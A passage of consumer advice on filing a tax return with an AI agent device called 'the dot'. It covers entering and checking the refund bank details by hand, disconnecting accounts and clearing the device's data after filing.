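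She should type in the refund account details herself, taking the routing and account numbers from her bank's app or a cheque, never from the agent's draft. Just before signing, she should compare every digit on the final form with the bank's numbers, since she cannot change the account once the IRS has accepted the return. If the account differs from last year's and she has not changed banks, she should stop and find out why.

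After filing, she should download a copy of the return, disconnect any accounts she connected, and clear the cookies in the dot's browser so it is no longer signed in anywhere. Disconnecting an app does not erase what the dot has already saved from it. To remove that data, she has to reset the dot, which also deletes its conversations and scheduled tasks.
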